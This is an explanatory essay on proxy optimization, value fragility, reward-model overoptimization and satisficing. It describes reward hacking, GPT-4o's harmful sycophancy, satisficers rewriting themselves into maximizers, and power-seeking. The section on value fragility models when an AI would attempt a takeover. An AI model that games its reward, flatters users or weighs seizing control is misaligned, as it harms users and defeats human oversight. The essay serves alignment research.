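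Wentworth also sketched a model of which errors matter. Let x* be the best outcome according to people's true utility u, and let d be a small change to it. Then

u(x* + d) ≈ u(x*) − ½(λ₁d₁² + λ₂d₂² + …),

where dᵢ is the size of the change in direction i, and λᵢ measures how sharply utility falls in that direction. If an AI can change the world only in directions where λ is small, a wrong goal does little harm. If it can also move in directions where λ is large, a slightly wrong goal may be costly. Wentworth warned that this toy model has many problems, and it covers only small changes.

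Within that limit, the model gives sensible results in the allocation example. Suppose people's utility is logarithmic with equal weights, but the AI's weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The AI divides the budget into 50, 30 and 20, and people lose as much utility as if the whole budget had shrunk by 7%. The direction of an error matters too. If people's weights make 45, 45 and 10 the best division, moving a unit from good 3 to good 1 reduces their utility nearly three times as much as moving one from good 2 to good 1.

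### Errors that are small everywhere

A short proof by Wentworth shows that a maximizer does little harm if its proxy is nearly right about every outcome. Let u be true utility and p the proxy, and suppose they never differ by more than ε on any outcome the AI could choose. Let x_u be the outcome with the highest true utility and x_p the one with the highest proxy score. Then

u(x_p) ≥ p(x_p) − ε ≥ p(x_u) − ε ≥ u(x_u) − 2ε.

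The first and last steps hold because the proxy is never off by more than ε, and the middle step holds because no outcome has a higher proxy score than x_p. People therefore lose at most 2ε, however powerful the AI is.

If an AI maximizes a proxy for value that is never off by more than ε, its choice is sure to be acceptable when the best outcome beats the threshold by at least 2ε. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale, where a best feasible future has value 1, a proxy never off by more than 0.05 would guarantee a near-best future, and one never off by more than 0.25 would guarantee a mostly-great future. A lower standard of success therefore permits larger errors, as the optimist hopes. But if the AI maximizes a reward received at every step of a long process, the bound on its loss is 2ε per step, and small losses could add up.

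It is difficult for an AI's goals to be nearly right about every outcome. Wentworth describes Goodhart's law as a problem of generalization, because a proxy that works in one situation can fail completely in another. In his example, British officials who wanted to get rid of snakes offered a reward for dead ones, and people began to farm them. The number of dead snakes was then no longer even a rough measure of what the officials wanted.

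A proxy can even match people's utility in every familiar case and still fail elsewhere. Suppose people's utility is (ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃)/3, the proxy is (ln x₁ + ln x₂)/2, and people have only ever seen budgets of various sizes split evenly. The two functions agree in all of those cases. But the AI still divides a budget of 100 into 50, 50 and 0, and the gap between the functions grows without limit as x₃ approaches 0.

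The bound's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a proxy to do well. The proof uses only two outcomes, so it requires only that the proxy not overrate the AI's choice or underrate the best outcome by more than ε. Errors about outcomes that still get low scores do no harm. One critic of Wentworth's argument pointed out that a proxy can also succeed when its errors have no limit. Suppose the score is the sum of true value and an independent error, and the AI selects for higher and higher scores. If extremely high values are more common than extremely large errors, the highest scores come mainly from true value.

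Maier and colleagues argue that training always leaves some error, because the model may be unable to represent the ideal solution, the data are finite, and the training process may not find the best model available. They are surely right, but Wentworth proves that such error does not lead to disaster by itself. For that, the proxy must also be badly wrong about the outcome the AI chooses or about the best alternative. Tests on cases like the training data can't rule this out, because the AI may choose an outcome unlike any in those cases.

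### Accuracy without a single true utility

Wentworth's proof compares the proxy with one true utility function, but indeterminate values have several readings. If success on at least one reading is enough, the proxy only needs to be close to one of them, so indeterminacy gives developers more targets.

A proxy may not be able to stay close to every reading. If two readings differ by D in the score they give some outcome, the proxy's score for that outcome must differ from at least one of theirs by D/2 or more. The proof then can't guarantee a loss smaller than D on both readings, however good the training is.

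Developers who want success on every reading can instead aim at v(x), the smallest margin that outcome x has on any reading. The margin on reading r is u_r(x) − t_r, the outcome's value minus the threshold. An outcome is acceptable on every reading exactly when v(x) is at least zero. If the proxy is always within ε of v, and some available outcome has a v of at least 2ε, the AI's choice is acceptable on every reading. So v is a definite target even if no reading is the true one, as long as it is definite which readings are admissible.

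In the allocation example, let an outcome's score be the amount of whichever good gets least. An even split exceeds the 15-unit minimum by 18.3 units, so a proxy for this score that is never off by more than about 9 units will satisfy every reading. To satisfy only the 5-unit minimum, it could be off by about 14. Indeterminacy therefore reduces the error developers can allow here, but their task remains feasible. If three readings each require 40 units of a different good, however, even the best division falls 6.7 units short on some reading, so even a perfectly accurate proxy can't satisfy all three.

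Like Steiner, Wentworth doubts that a privileged standard exists for judging extreme cases. Developers could treat all outcomes in these cases as unacceptable, but they would have to know where the readings stop giving clear answers.

Indeterminacy in human values does little to make a proxy acceptable if it leaves out something people care about. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks how much about people's utility must be definite for an argument like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's to work. Their condition for a guaranteed loss excludes any utility function with a lower limit, and even when the condition holds, optimization may leave people better off than they are now. In one of Neth's examples, people care about x + y, an AI maximizes x alone, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. The AI ends with x at about 4.25 and y at 0. People gain if x and y both started at 2, but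 lose if both started at 3.

Neth's Actual Balance condition holds if the world now has more than the minimum of some attribute that the proxy omits, and every possible state with only the minimum is worse than the present. When the condition holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now. This result requires only a ranking of outcomes, which can be incomplete. If a world without friendship would be worse than the present one on every reading of human values, an AI that ends friendship does harm on every reading, even if the readings differ on almost everything else. The theorem is about the end result of optimization, so the harm could take a long time to appear.

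### Value fragility and AI takeover

In 2024 Carlsmith returned to value fragility and separated it from other claims often combined with it. One is that people with slightly different psychologies would still have different values after ideal reflection. That could be false even if value is fragile, because many starting points might lead to the same values. It could also be true but matter little, if slightly different values led to similar futures. People should expect to dislike one another's ideal futures only if value is fragile and their values would still differ after reflection. Another claim is that real agents will optimize as intensely as the argument assumes. Carlsmith thinks this is far from certain, even for very intelligent AIs.

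Carlsmith worries that the usual example of an AI that wants only paperclips makes fragility look more obvious than it is, because wanting only paperclips is far more than a slight departure from human values. He asks readers to consider instead an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly wrong ideas of all three. It is much less clear how much optimization, and in what circumstances, would make this AI act very differently from one with the right ideas. Carlsmith thinks optimization must be fairly extreme before similar values recommend very different actions, but he considers it an open question how extreme.

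Some values are also easy to satisfy, so fragility between two agents' values need not hold in both directions. An agent that wants at least one paperclip would be satisfied with a world built by a paperclip maximizer, although the maximizer would be unhappy with a world containing only one.

An AI could also avoid the problem by caring somewhat about how things go by people's standards. Suppose it puts 99% of its weight on its own projects and 1% on people's, with logarithmic returns to each. It then leaves people 1% of all resources, or 200 million of the 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect. Someone content with a common-sense utopia loses almost nothing, but someone whose values are linear in resources loses 99% of the possible value. If the AI's returns are linear instead, people get nothing, because the AI gains more from spending each unit of resources on its own projects.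 Carlsmith adds that the AI must know how to help people effectively and keep its own preferences from distorting the help.

Carlsmith remains unsure that a future with many powerful agents would be safer, since they might divide the universe and fill it with paperclips, staples and thumbtacks. Many people expect a healthier result when agents with different values live together. He thinks the idea deserves more study but has not found a strong argument for it. One reader suggested that agents might value leaving others free to run their own part of the future. Each could then optimize intensely within its own borders without threatening the rest.

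Value fragility also affects whether an AI would try to take control. If takeover were extremely easy, fragility would hardly matter, because an AI that expected a human-run world to give it 99% of what it wanted might still take over for the last 1%. Fragility matters much more when an attempt might fail. Suppose that, by the AI's own standards, a successful takeover is worth 1, a failed one 0 and continued human control c. Leaving aside any reluctance about the methods, an attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is greater than c. If the AI would find a human-run future almost worthless, c might be 0.01, and a 2% chance of success would be enough. If the AI is easily satisfied, c might be 0.99, and the chance of success would have to be above 99%.

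An AI can therefore be content with a future that people run, even if its goals are too inaccurate for its ideal future to be acceptable. Carlsmith suggests that people could make this more likely by credibly committing to share power with AIs, so that the AIs would find human control at least tolerable.

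## Do trained AI systems drift to extremes when many answers are acceptable?

Most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort about 35,000 short queries from real users, and it classified three quarters of them as allowing more than one valid response. Developers train chatbots to score well on a proxy for what people want. Trained language models are therefore a small-scale test of the optimistic reply, because they combine a large acceptable region with an imperfect proxy.

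Language models are not pure maximizers. A model first learns to predict human text. Its developers then train it to score higher on the proxy, but they stop long before it gives the highest-scoring answer possible. When used, it chooses its words partly at random. Experiments on such models can show whether, and how soon, pursuing a proxy pulls answers away from what people want, but not what an agent would do if it searched all possible futures for the best one. Moderate behaviour in a chatbot is therefore weak evidence about a true maximizer. Excess, such as overlong answers, is stronger evidence because even mild optimization produced it, though overlong answers are very different from a catastrophe.

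### Quality rises and then falls

The usual proxy is a reward model, which is trained on human comparisons to score answers. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a language model is optimized too far for that score. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its score as true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. They optimized a language model against each proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, a limited form of optimization that draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell.

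Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the optimized model's answers have moved from the original model's. The gold score R starts at zero and closely follows these curves:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later. With best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at e (about 2.7) times the peak distance. In best-of-n, distance grows very slowly with n, because the KL divergence is only log n − (n − 1)/n. If quality peaked at n = 150, the formula implies that n would have to reach about 26 million to erase the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up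 to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. Modest random error alone would slow the rise in quality but not reverse it. For example, if longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, the proxy learns to reward length, even in answers far longer than any in that data. In other experiments, Gao and colleagues found that optimized models wrote very long answers when short ones would have been better.

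This supports the counter-reply's claim about proxies, but it doesn't test indeterminacy, because the gold model gives a single exact ranking. A falling gold score also doesn't mean that answers have become unacceptable, since just past the peak they are still better on average than the original model's.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for the same pattern outside language. They trained agents in small simulated worlds, such as grids with a goal in one corner, using proxies that ranged from close to the true reward to almost unrelated to it. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, so a faulty proxy does not always produce a fall. The percentage depends on the mix of worlds and proxies they chose and is not an estimate for real systems.

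They explain this geometrically. They describe each way of behaving by how often the agent takes each action in each situation. The possible descriptions form a region with flat sides, and reward is a linear function on it, like the linear AI's score in the allocation example. Suppose people value units of the three goods at 2, 3 and 1, the proxy values them at 3, 2 and 1, and training starts from an even split. The proxy score rises fastest if units move from good 3 to good 1, until the split is 66.7, 33.3 and 0. This raises the total value to people from 200 to 233. Good 3 has now run out, so training moves along a side of the triangle of possible allocations, shifting units from good 2 to good 1. The total value to people falls back to 200 at the corner, where all 100 units are in good 1.

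This geometry suggests when to stop training. If the proxy's direction is at most an angle θ from the direction people would prefer, any step within 90° − θ of the proxy's direction is safe. In the example θ is 60°, so steps up to 30° from the proxy's direction are safe. The first stretch follows that direction exactly, but the second is 60° away from it, so training should stop at the turn. Karwowski and colleagues use this geometry to derive a stopping method that provably avoids the fall. The method has two drawbacks: people get 233 when the best division for them is worth 300, and the designers need to know roughly how wrong the proxy could be.

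#### More data and larger models

How far developers can safely go depends on how much they know about people's preferences. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The greatest improvement in quality was roughly proportional to

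√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developers allow. Once K exceeds about log M, further optimization brings no more improvement and risks making the answers worse.

The formula implies that improvement grows very slowly with extra data. If data is the limiting factor, doubling the improvement requires raising the number of comparisons, M, to the fourth power, for example from a thousand to a trillion. The exact rate is uncertain. For the smallest proxies, a curve in log M fitted about as well as one in √log M, and under that curve the same doubling would take only a million comparisons. The theory also assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of every other's, a weakness shared by Marklund and colleagues' model. Still, developers can use the result to decide in advance how far to optimize.

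Larger reward models helped in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where β shrank smoothly as the proxy grew. The size of the language model being optimized made little difference, but they tried only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews later work, reports that a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion when both learned directly from preferences. It also cites evidence that more capable agents often exploit a badly specified reward, earning a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker agents. These findings are compatible if scale helps when it improves the proxy but hurts when it only makes the model better at maximizing the proxy.

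Developers can also collect new human judgments and retrain the reward model during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that this slows overoptimization but helps less with each round. The formula for reinforcement learning gives the same result under some simplifying assumptions. Splitting the training into k rounds adds βd log k to final quality, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two.

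### Harmless features in excess

A gold score doesn't show what has gone wrong with the answers, but studies of particular features, such as length, do. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested a length penalty in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. These methods produce the same rise and fall in quality. The penalty changed the trade-off between quality and distance from the original model, but it didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. This fits Yudkowsky's warning about forbidding one extreme solution, since a model that can't gain by writing more can still exploit the proxy's other errors.

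Overused words show that a small preference can produce a large excess. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, asked two versions of Meta's Llama model to continue 9,853 medical abstracts. One version had only learned to predict text, while the other had also learned from human feedback. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the first version's text and 51.4 times in the second's, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The second version used 814 words significantly more often than the first did, and it used 813 of those significantly more often than the human authors did.

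To test whether human feedback could be the cause, Juzek and Ward showed people pairs of abstracts similar in content and length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. The participants came from countries in the Global South, where companies often recruit people to rate answers. They preferred the abstract with more of these words, but only by 52.4% to 47.6%. When that abstract contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, only 46.6% preferred it. Juzek and Ward noticed this reversal after the fact and want more data, but it is what one would expect if training had amplified a mild preference beyond what people like.

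The two Llama versions also differ in other training, so human feedback may not explain the whole increase. It is also debatable whether anything has gone wrong, since an abstract with "nuanced" in it is acceptable, and the people who rate answers may like words that annoy other readers. The excess shows up only across thousands of texts, so raters can easily miss it when they judge one answer at a time.

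Models can also drift towards flattery, which is less innocent. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its ChatGPT model GPT-4o that made it noticeably more flattering. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main reward that had been "holding sycophancy in check".

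This case resembles the example of answer length in that a little encouragement is welcome in many conversations and a thumbs-up is usually a sign of a good answer. The outcome was worse because some of the new answers could do harm on almost any reading of what users want. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* adds that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users. Users do disagree about personality, but few would want encouragement to act recklessly. A shift in the balance between two rewards was enough to move the model outside the range of behavior that nearly everyone accepts.

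In the best-documented case from 2026, OpenAI's models, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its responses therefore mentioned them about 78 times as often as the rest. The reward for sounding nerdy favoured answers with creatures in them. When OpenAI compared answers to the same problem, those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" tended to score higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

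The habit also spread to answers outside the Nerdy setting, although OpenAI had applied the reward only within it. As mentions of goblins increased within the setting during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion outside it. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then strengthened the habit, because later training used answers the models had written. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, so OpenAI had to instruct it separately not to talk about goblins when it wrote code.

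This case offers evidence for both sides. A reward meant to encourage playfulness made harmless mentions of goblins far more common than anybody wanted, even in settings where nobody had rewarded them. But almost every answer that mentioned a goblin was still usable, and OpenAI found the cause and largely removed it. It could do so because goblins are easy to notice and count. Even so, mentions had already risen by 175% when OpenAI first measured them, and it didn't find the rise alarming, so a less noticeable excess could last much longer.

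### Answers that are too alike

Language models tend to give the same few answers to open questions, whereas the optimistic reply assumes an AI could land anywhere in the acceptable region. Jiang and colleagues asked each model 100 open questions, 50 times each, and measured how similar its answers were on a scale where answers to unrelated questions score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, most described it as a river.

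Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open, but one of their experiments suggests how training could contribute. They collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and compared them with the scores of reward models. The scores matched the ratings less well among answers that people considered similarly good. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, which trains language models to favour one of them. Some of the weaker match is to be expected, because any imperfect measure does worse when differences are small. But the mechanism is plausible, and it would also apply where people's values leave two answers unranked, because a reward model still scores both and training favours the one with the higher score.

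The evidence for narrowing is weaker than it first looked. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to the same question will always resemble one another more than answers to unrelated questions. When they compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, 20% to 32% had a similarity above 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some effect remains. But neither study measured how much people's answers vary, so we can't tell whether the models are unusually repetitive.

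Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the question about time with 15 newer models. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the other comparisons were spread across many images, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a weaver. Answers about time were among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably produced more variety, which suggests the models can give other acceptable answers but rarely do so by default.

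This is evidence against the idea that models choose at random, but it doesn't show that they go to extremes, because comparing time to a river is a very ordinary metaphor. In this respect the models are more like the logarithmic AI, which stays near the middle, than the linear one. Each answer is fine by itself, and something is lost only if people also value variety across the answers that millions of users receive.

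### Holding a quantity at a set level

Some goals require the right amount of something, and exceeding that amount is a mistake. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models respect such limits over a long series of decisions. They ran each test 10 times on each of two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, with 100 steps per run. In the simplest test, the model had to keep a quantity near a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step, the model could add some amount or wait. It earned a point for each unit it added, but whenever the quantity was more than 10 units off target, it lost 10 points for every unit of the difference. The researchers gave the model the rules, its past actions and its rewards.

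Both models largely succeeded with one quantity. With two independent quantities, they often managed both well for a while, then let one grow out of control. In one run, GPT-4o mini added more and more of the second quantity until, at step 99, it added 325 units to a total already more than 10,000 above the target. That step gained 325 points and lost about 110,000.

Another test had no target, but the rewards for two goods diminished as their totals grew, and the model lost points when the totals became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku had 10 units to allocate at each step. It started out balanced, then gave all 10 to the first good from step 11 onwards, finishing with 1,076 units of one and 154 of the other. Under the test's logarithmic formula, this earned about 254 points from harvesting, compared with 337 for an even split. The penalties for imbalance were far larger than either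 figure. Explicitly telling the models to balance the goods helped but didn't eliminate the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish their raw logs but no overall failure rates. They describe failures as rare with one quantity and systematic with two, though some runs went well from start to finish. With only ten runs per model, any failure rate would be a rough estimate.

These runs end in the extremes that the counter-reply predicts, but for a different reason. A maximizer of the stated rewards would have kept both quantities near their targets and divided the units evenly, so the models were giving up enormous amounts of reward. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may have been copying their own recent actions, or that training had taught them to treat more as better and to add up separate goals as if one could replace another. Adding up goals in this way would make them resemble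 the linear AI, but the experiment can't distinguish this explanation from copying.

One result points towards moderation. In a third test, the models earned a point for each unit they harvested from a resource that regrew faster when more of it was left. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, but GPT-4o mini took too little. In one run, GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then harvested 2, 3 and 4 units in rotation, although it could have taken 5 every time without reducing the stock. It was hardly maximizing its reward, but it was also stuck in a pattern, so its restraint may not have been deliberate.

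Models also don't always drift further as an interaction goes on. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far language models moved from their instructions over long exchanges, in rewriting tasks and when playing a customer. The drift levelled off, and simple reminders of the goal reduced it. Whether an error levels off or keeps growing seems to depend on the task.

Experiments in which several agents share a resource suggest that the model matters as well. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), groups of agents had to preserve a stock of fish, a pasture or clean water for 12 months, and no model succeeded in every run. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) reported that in one setting DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months, collected the greatest possible harvest and never took too much. The much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B used up the resource in little more than two months. But in *Evaluating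 Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of language models exhausted a supply of apples within 250 steps, while groups of people made theirs last for 1,000 steps even when the apples grew back more slowly.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini date from 2024 and are far weaker than the models of late 2026, so their failures may be weak evidence about current systems. If the cause was poor control, more capable models should do better, as DeepSeek-V3 did. But better control would not answer the counter-reply, which concerns agents that pursue a faulty proxy competently. Such an agent could hold a quantity exactly at its target and still be unsafe because the target is wrong.

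## Does satisficing remove the pull towards extremes?

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to explain how people decide when they can't find the best option. As *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (2025) summarizes it, agents lack the resources to compute the true optimum, so they stop searching once an option is good enough. Simon was not trying to make powerful agents safe. But if a maximizer is dangerous because it takes the highest-scoring option, an agent that accepts a good enough one sounds like a natural remedy.

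People now use the word for several designs. Even within reinforcement learning, researchers define it in different ways, as *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) points out. Three designs matter here:

- A capped maximizer maximizes a utility function that stops rising once the outcome is good enough.
- A threshold satisficer accepts any plan whose expected utility reaches a set level.
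- A stopping satisficer considers options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough.

### Capped maximizers

Yudkowsky tests the cap with a version of the sorcerer's apprentice. Someone tells an AI to fill a cauldron, which takes four buckets of water. If the AI's utility rises with the amount of water, 4,000 buckets are better than 4, so it floods the building. The designers might forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms, but it could then build other machines to carry the rest. So they cap its utility, making it 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise.

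The AI can't be certain of success, however, so its expected utility is now the probability that the cauldron is full. Suppose an ordinary plan succeeds 99.9% of the time. The AI could raise this to 99.99% by building more machines to refill the cauldron in case one breaks or somebody removes water. A maximizer prefers this extreme plan because it is more likely to succeed. The cap removes the incentive to add more water but not the incentive to seek more certainty, as with Armstrong's AI whose goal was to make exactly 15 widgets.

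Giving the AI a penalty for each precaution would help. Suppose each new precaution cuts the probability of failure to a tenth, and the penalty subtracts a millionth of the value of a full cauldron from the AI's score. Starting from a 99.9% chance of success, the AI takes three more precautions and stops, because a fourth would add only 0.0000009 of that value, which is less than the penalty. But the penalty has to include whatever people lose. If it includes only electricity, the AI has no reason to avoid a precaution that uses little power, such as locking everyone out of the building.

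In the allocation example, an AI with a capped goal can still choose an extreme. Suppose success means delivering at least 50 units of good 1, each good must get at least 5, and the amount of good 1 delivered varies around the amount sent with a standard deviation of 5 units. Sending 70, 15 and 15 units of the three goods is acceptable on every reading and succeeds 99.997% of the time. The AI chooses 90, 5 and 5 instead, taking 20 units from the other goods to raise its chance of success by the last 0.003 percentage points.

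Now suppose success means delivering at least 15 units of every good, and all three amounts vary in this way. The division 70, 15 and 15 succeeds only 25% of the time, because goods 2 and 3 each have an even chance of falling short. An even split succeeds 99.96% of the time, so the AI chooses it. Maximizing the probability of success therefore moves the AI away from the edge of the acceptable region when the cap covers everything people need. The AI may still use extreme methods, such as taking over its suppliers to make deliveries more reliable.

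### Threshold satisficers

A satisficer with a threshold of 99.9% has no need to exceed it. But flooding the room also passes that threshold, so the agent may choose that plan. Yudkowsky points out that the choice then depends on any other part of the agent that ranks plans. For instance, a process that suggests plans might try to minimize disk space, and flooding the room might be the shortest plan to write down.

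Suppose a threshold satisficer in the allocation example must give good 1 at least 50 units and every other good at least 5, the minimum on the most lenient reading. Its behaviour then depends entirely on how it chooses among the divisions that meet both requirements.

| How the AI chooses | Its choice | Acceptable on every reading |
|---|---|---|
| As much of good 1 as possible | 90, 5, 5 | No |
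| At random | Varies | 25% of the time |
| As little of good 1 as possible, dividing the rest at random | 50 units of good 1 | 50% of the time |
| As close as possible to an even split | 50, 25, 25 | Yes |

The threshold is the same in every row. It rules out too little of good 1 and does nothing to rule out too much.

A threshold on expected utility also allows strange gambles. A commenter on Armstrong's work described an agent that accepts any option with an expected yield of at least 9 paperclips. It would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of 10¹⁰¹ paperclips because the expected number is 10, even though it would almost certainly get none. A capped maximizer would reject this gamble and make 9 paperclips.

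#### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximizer?

Armstrong argues in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011) that a threshold satisficer could be as dangerous as a maximizer if it can rewrite itself. For any utility function U,

E[U, if an agent maximizes U] ≥ E[U, if an agent satisfices U],

because a maximizer always makes the choice with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. So if a satisficer has a complicated plan that would reach its threshold, it could also reach it by becoming a maximizer and leaving the details for later. If rewriting itself is easy, this is the simpler plan. Armstrong allows for an exception where other agents punish maximizers, and one commenter thought this important, since an agent with modest demands provokes less opposition.

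Other commenters objected that a satisficer already above its threshold has no reason to change. Armstrong replied that it has no reason not to change either, since becoming a maximizer would also meet the threshold. "Want" is therefore too strong a word for most cases. But in one commenter's example, the agent does have a reason to change. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, but she can refuse and get 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is 8.5. Becoming a maximizer would make her hold out for 10 and raise her expected total to 9, so she has to rewrite herself to reach her target.

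Sally could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy in advance, including the refusal, and sticking to it. She would then act like a maximizer on the show without becoming one. Her difficulty also comes from her ambitious target, since 9 is the most she can expect. With a target of 8.5, she could have stayed a satisficer. This suggests that modest targets reduce the pressure to become a maximizer, though they also make more plans acceptable.

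By 2015 Armstrong had concluded that the main problem with a satisficer is that its behaviour is undefined. He imagined an agent that can reach its threshold by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. It could just press the button, but it could also first become a maximizer of almost anything, or send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese. Designers who expect a satisficer to do only the minimum required have to specify separately what "minimum" means, because the threshold doesn't define it.

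One reader of the 2011 post thought satisficing several goals at once would be safer, because maximizing one could ruin the others. Armstrong answered that several thresholds reduce to one. If an agent needs U₁ to be at least N₁ and U₂ at least N₂, it can use the smaller of U₁ − N₁ and U₂ − N₂ as its utility and require that to be at least zero. The reader accepted the mathematics but replied that the more goals an agent has to satisfy, the harder it is to neglect something related to them. The allocation example supports this reply when the additional goals are the right ones, since a floor of 15 units for every good makes even a maximizer's choice acceptable on every reading.

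### Stopping satisficers

A stopping satisficer is closest to what Simon had in mind, and its choice depends on the order in which it considers options. Suppose it again needs at least 50 units of good 1 and 5 of each other good. If it starts from an even split and gradually moves units from goods 2 and 3 to good 1, it stops at 50, 25 and 25, which is acceptable on every reading. If it considers 90, 5 and 5 first, it stops there. If it considers divisions in random order, it in effect picks at random from those that pass, and its choice is acceptable on every reading 25% of the time.

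People usually think of familiar options first, which may be why human satisficers rarely do anything bizarre. An AI might do the same if it learned to plan from human examples. Language models often compare time to a river, which suggests that the first options they generate can be very ordinary. But an AI that generates plans with an optimizer may find extreme plans first, and it would then have no reason to look for a moderate one.

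Some satisficing agents stop searching because planning uses resources. In *Mechanism-Based Intelligence*, an agent subtracts a penalty for planning from its utility and stops when more planning would add more to the penalty than to the utility. It is still maximizing, but its objective includes the penalty. Suppose the best plan it has found after T steps scores 1 − 1/T and each step adds κ to the penalty. It stops after 1/√κ steps, so if better computers make κ 100 times smaller, it searches for 10 times as many steps. Any protection the penalty provides will therefore weaken as computers improve, which isn't true of a fixed standard.

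### Satisficing and power

An agent that settles for a modest outcome might still seek power to secure it. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) studies satisficers that choose at random among the outcomes at or above a threshold. In its simplest example, the game character Pac-Man can die at once or survive and end up with either a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in any order and the threshold is 3, a satisficer is at least as likely to survive as to die. In two of the six possible orders, death is worth 0 and the satisficer always survives. In the other four, death and one fruit both meet the threshold, so it survives half the time.

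On average, the satisficer survives two thirds of the time. So do a maximizer, which dies in two of the six orders, and an agent that picks an outcome at random. Satisficing doesn't change the average, because the tendency to survive comes from the number of outcomes, and the agent survives in two of the three. Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version for a wide range of agents. Roughly, if one set of outcomes contains n copies of another, at least n times as many rearrangements of the utilities lead the agent to favour the larger set as lead it to favour the smaller.

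The theorem concerns agents that can choose a final outcome and bring it about, not agents that behave at random. It also counts rearrangements of utilities, but developers don't produce an AI's goals by shuffling utilities. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that people will build power-seeking AI, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* argues that theorems of this kind fall well short of supporting the usual warnings about it. The result is still a useful check on the hope that satisficing removes the pull towards extremes, because a low threshold gives no protection if most of the plans that pass it involve gaining power.

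### Aiming at a target

A target limits how far an agent may overshoot, which a satisficer's threshold does not. The SatisfIA project, which grew out of work by Jobst Heitzig and Clément Dumas, designs agents with targets. One of its motives, according to *Aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction*, is that there may be no universally agreeable moral truths, and so no utility function that an AI could safely maximize. Its agents receive an aspiration, which is a constraint on what should happen, and are not built on the assumption that more of anything is better.

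In the simplest version, which *Aspiration based designs 2 formal framework basic algorithm* sets out, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a target. At each step it does the following:

1. For each action, it works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still achieve afterwards.
2. It gives each action its own target, which is the value in that range closest to the current target.
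3. It picks one action whose target is no higher than the current one, and another whose target is no lower.
4. It chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make their targets average out to the current one.
5. Once it sees the result, it moves its target to the same relative position in the new range of possible totals.

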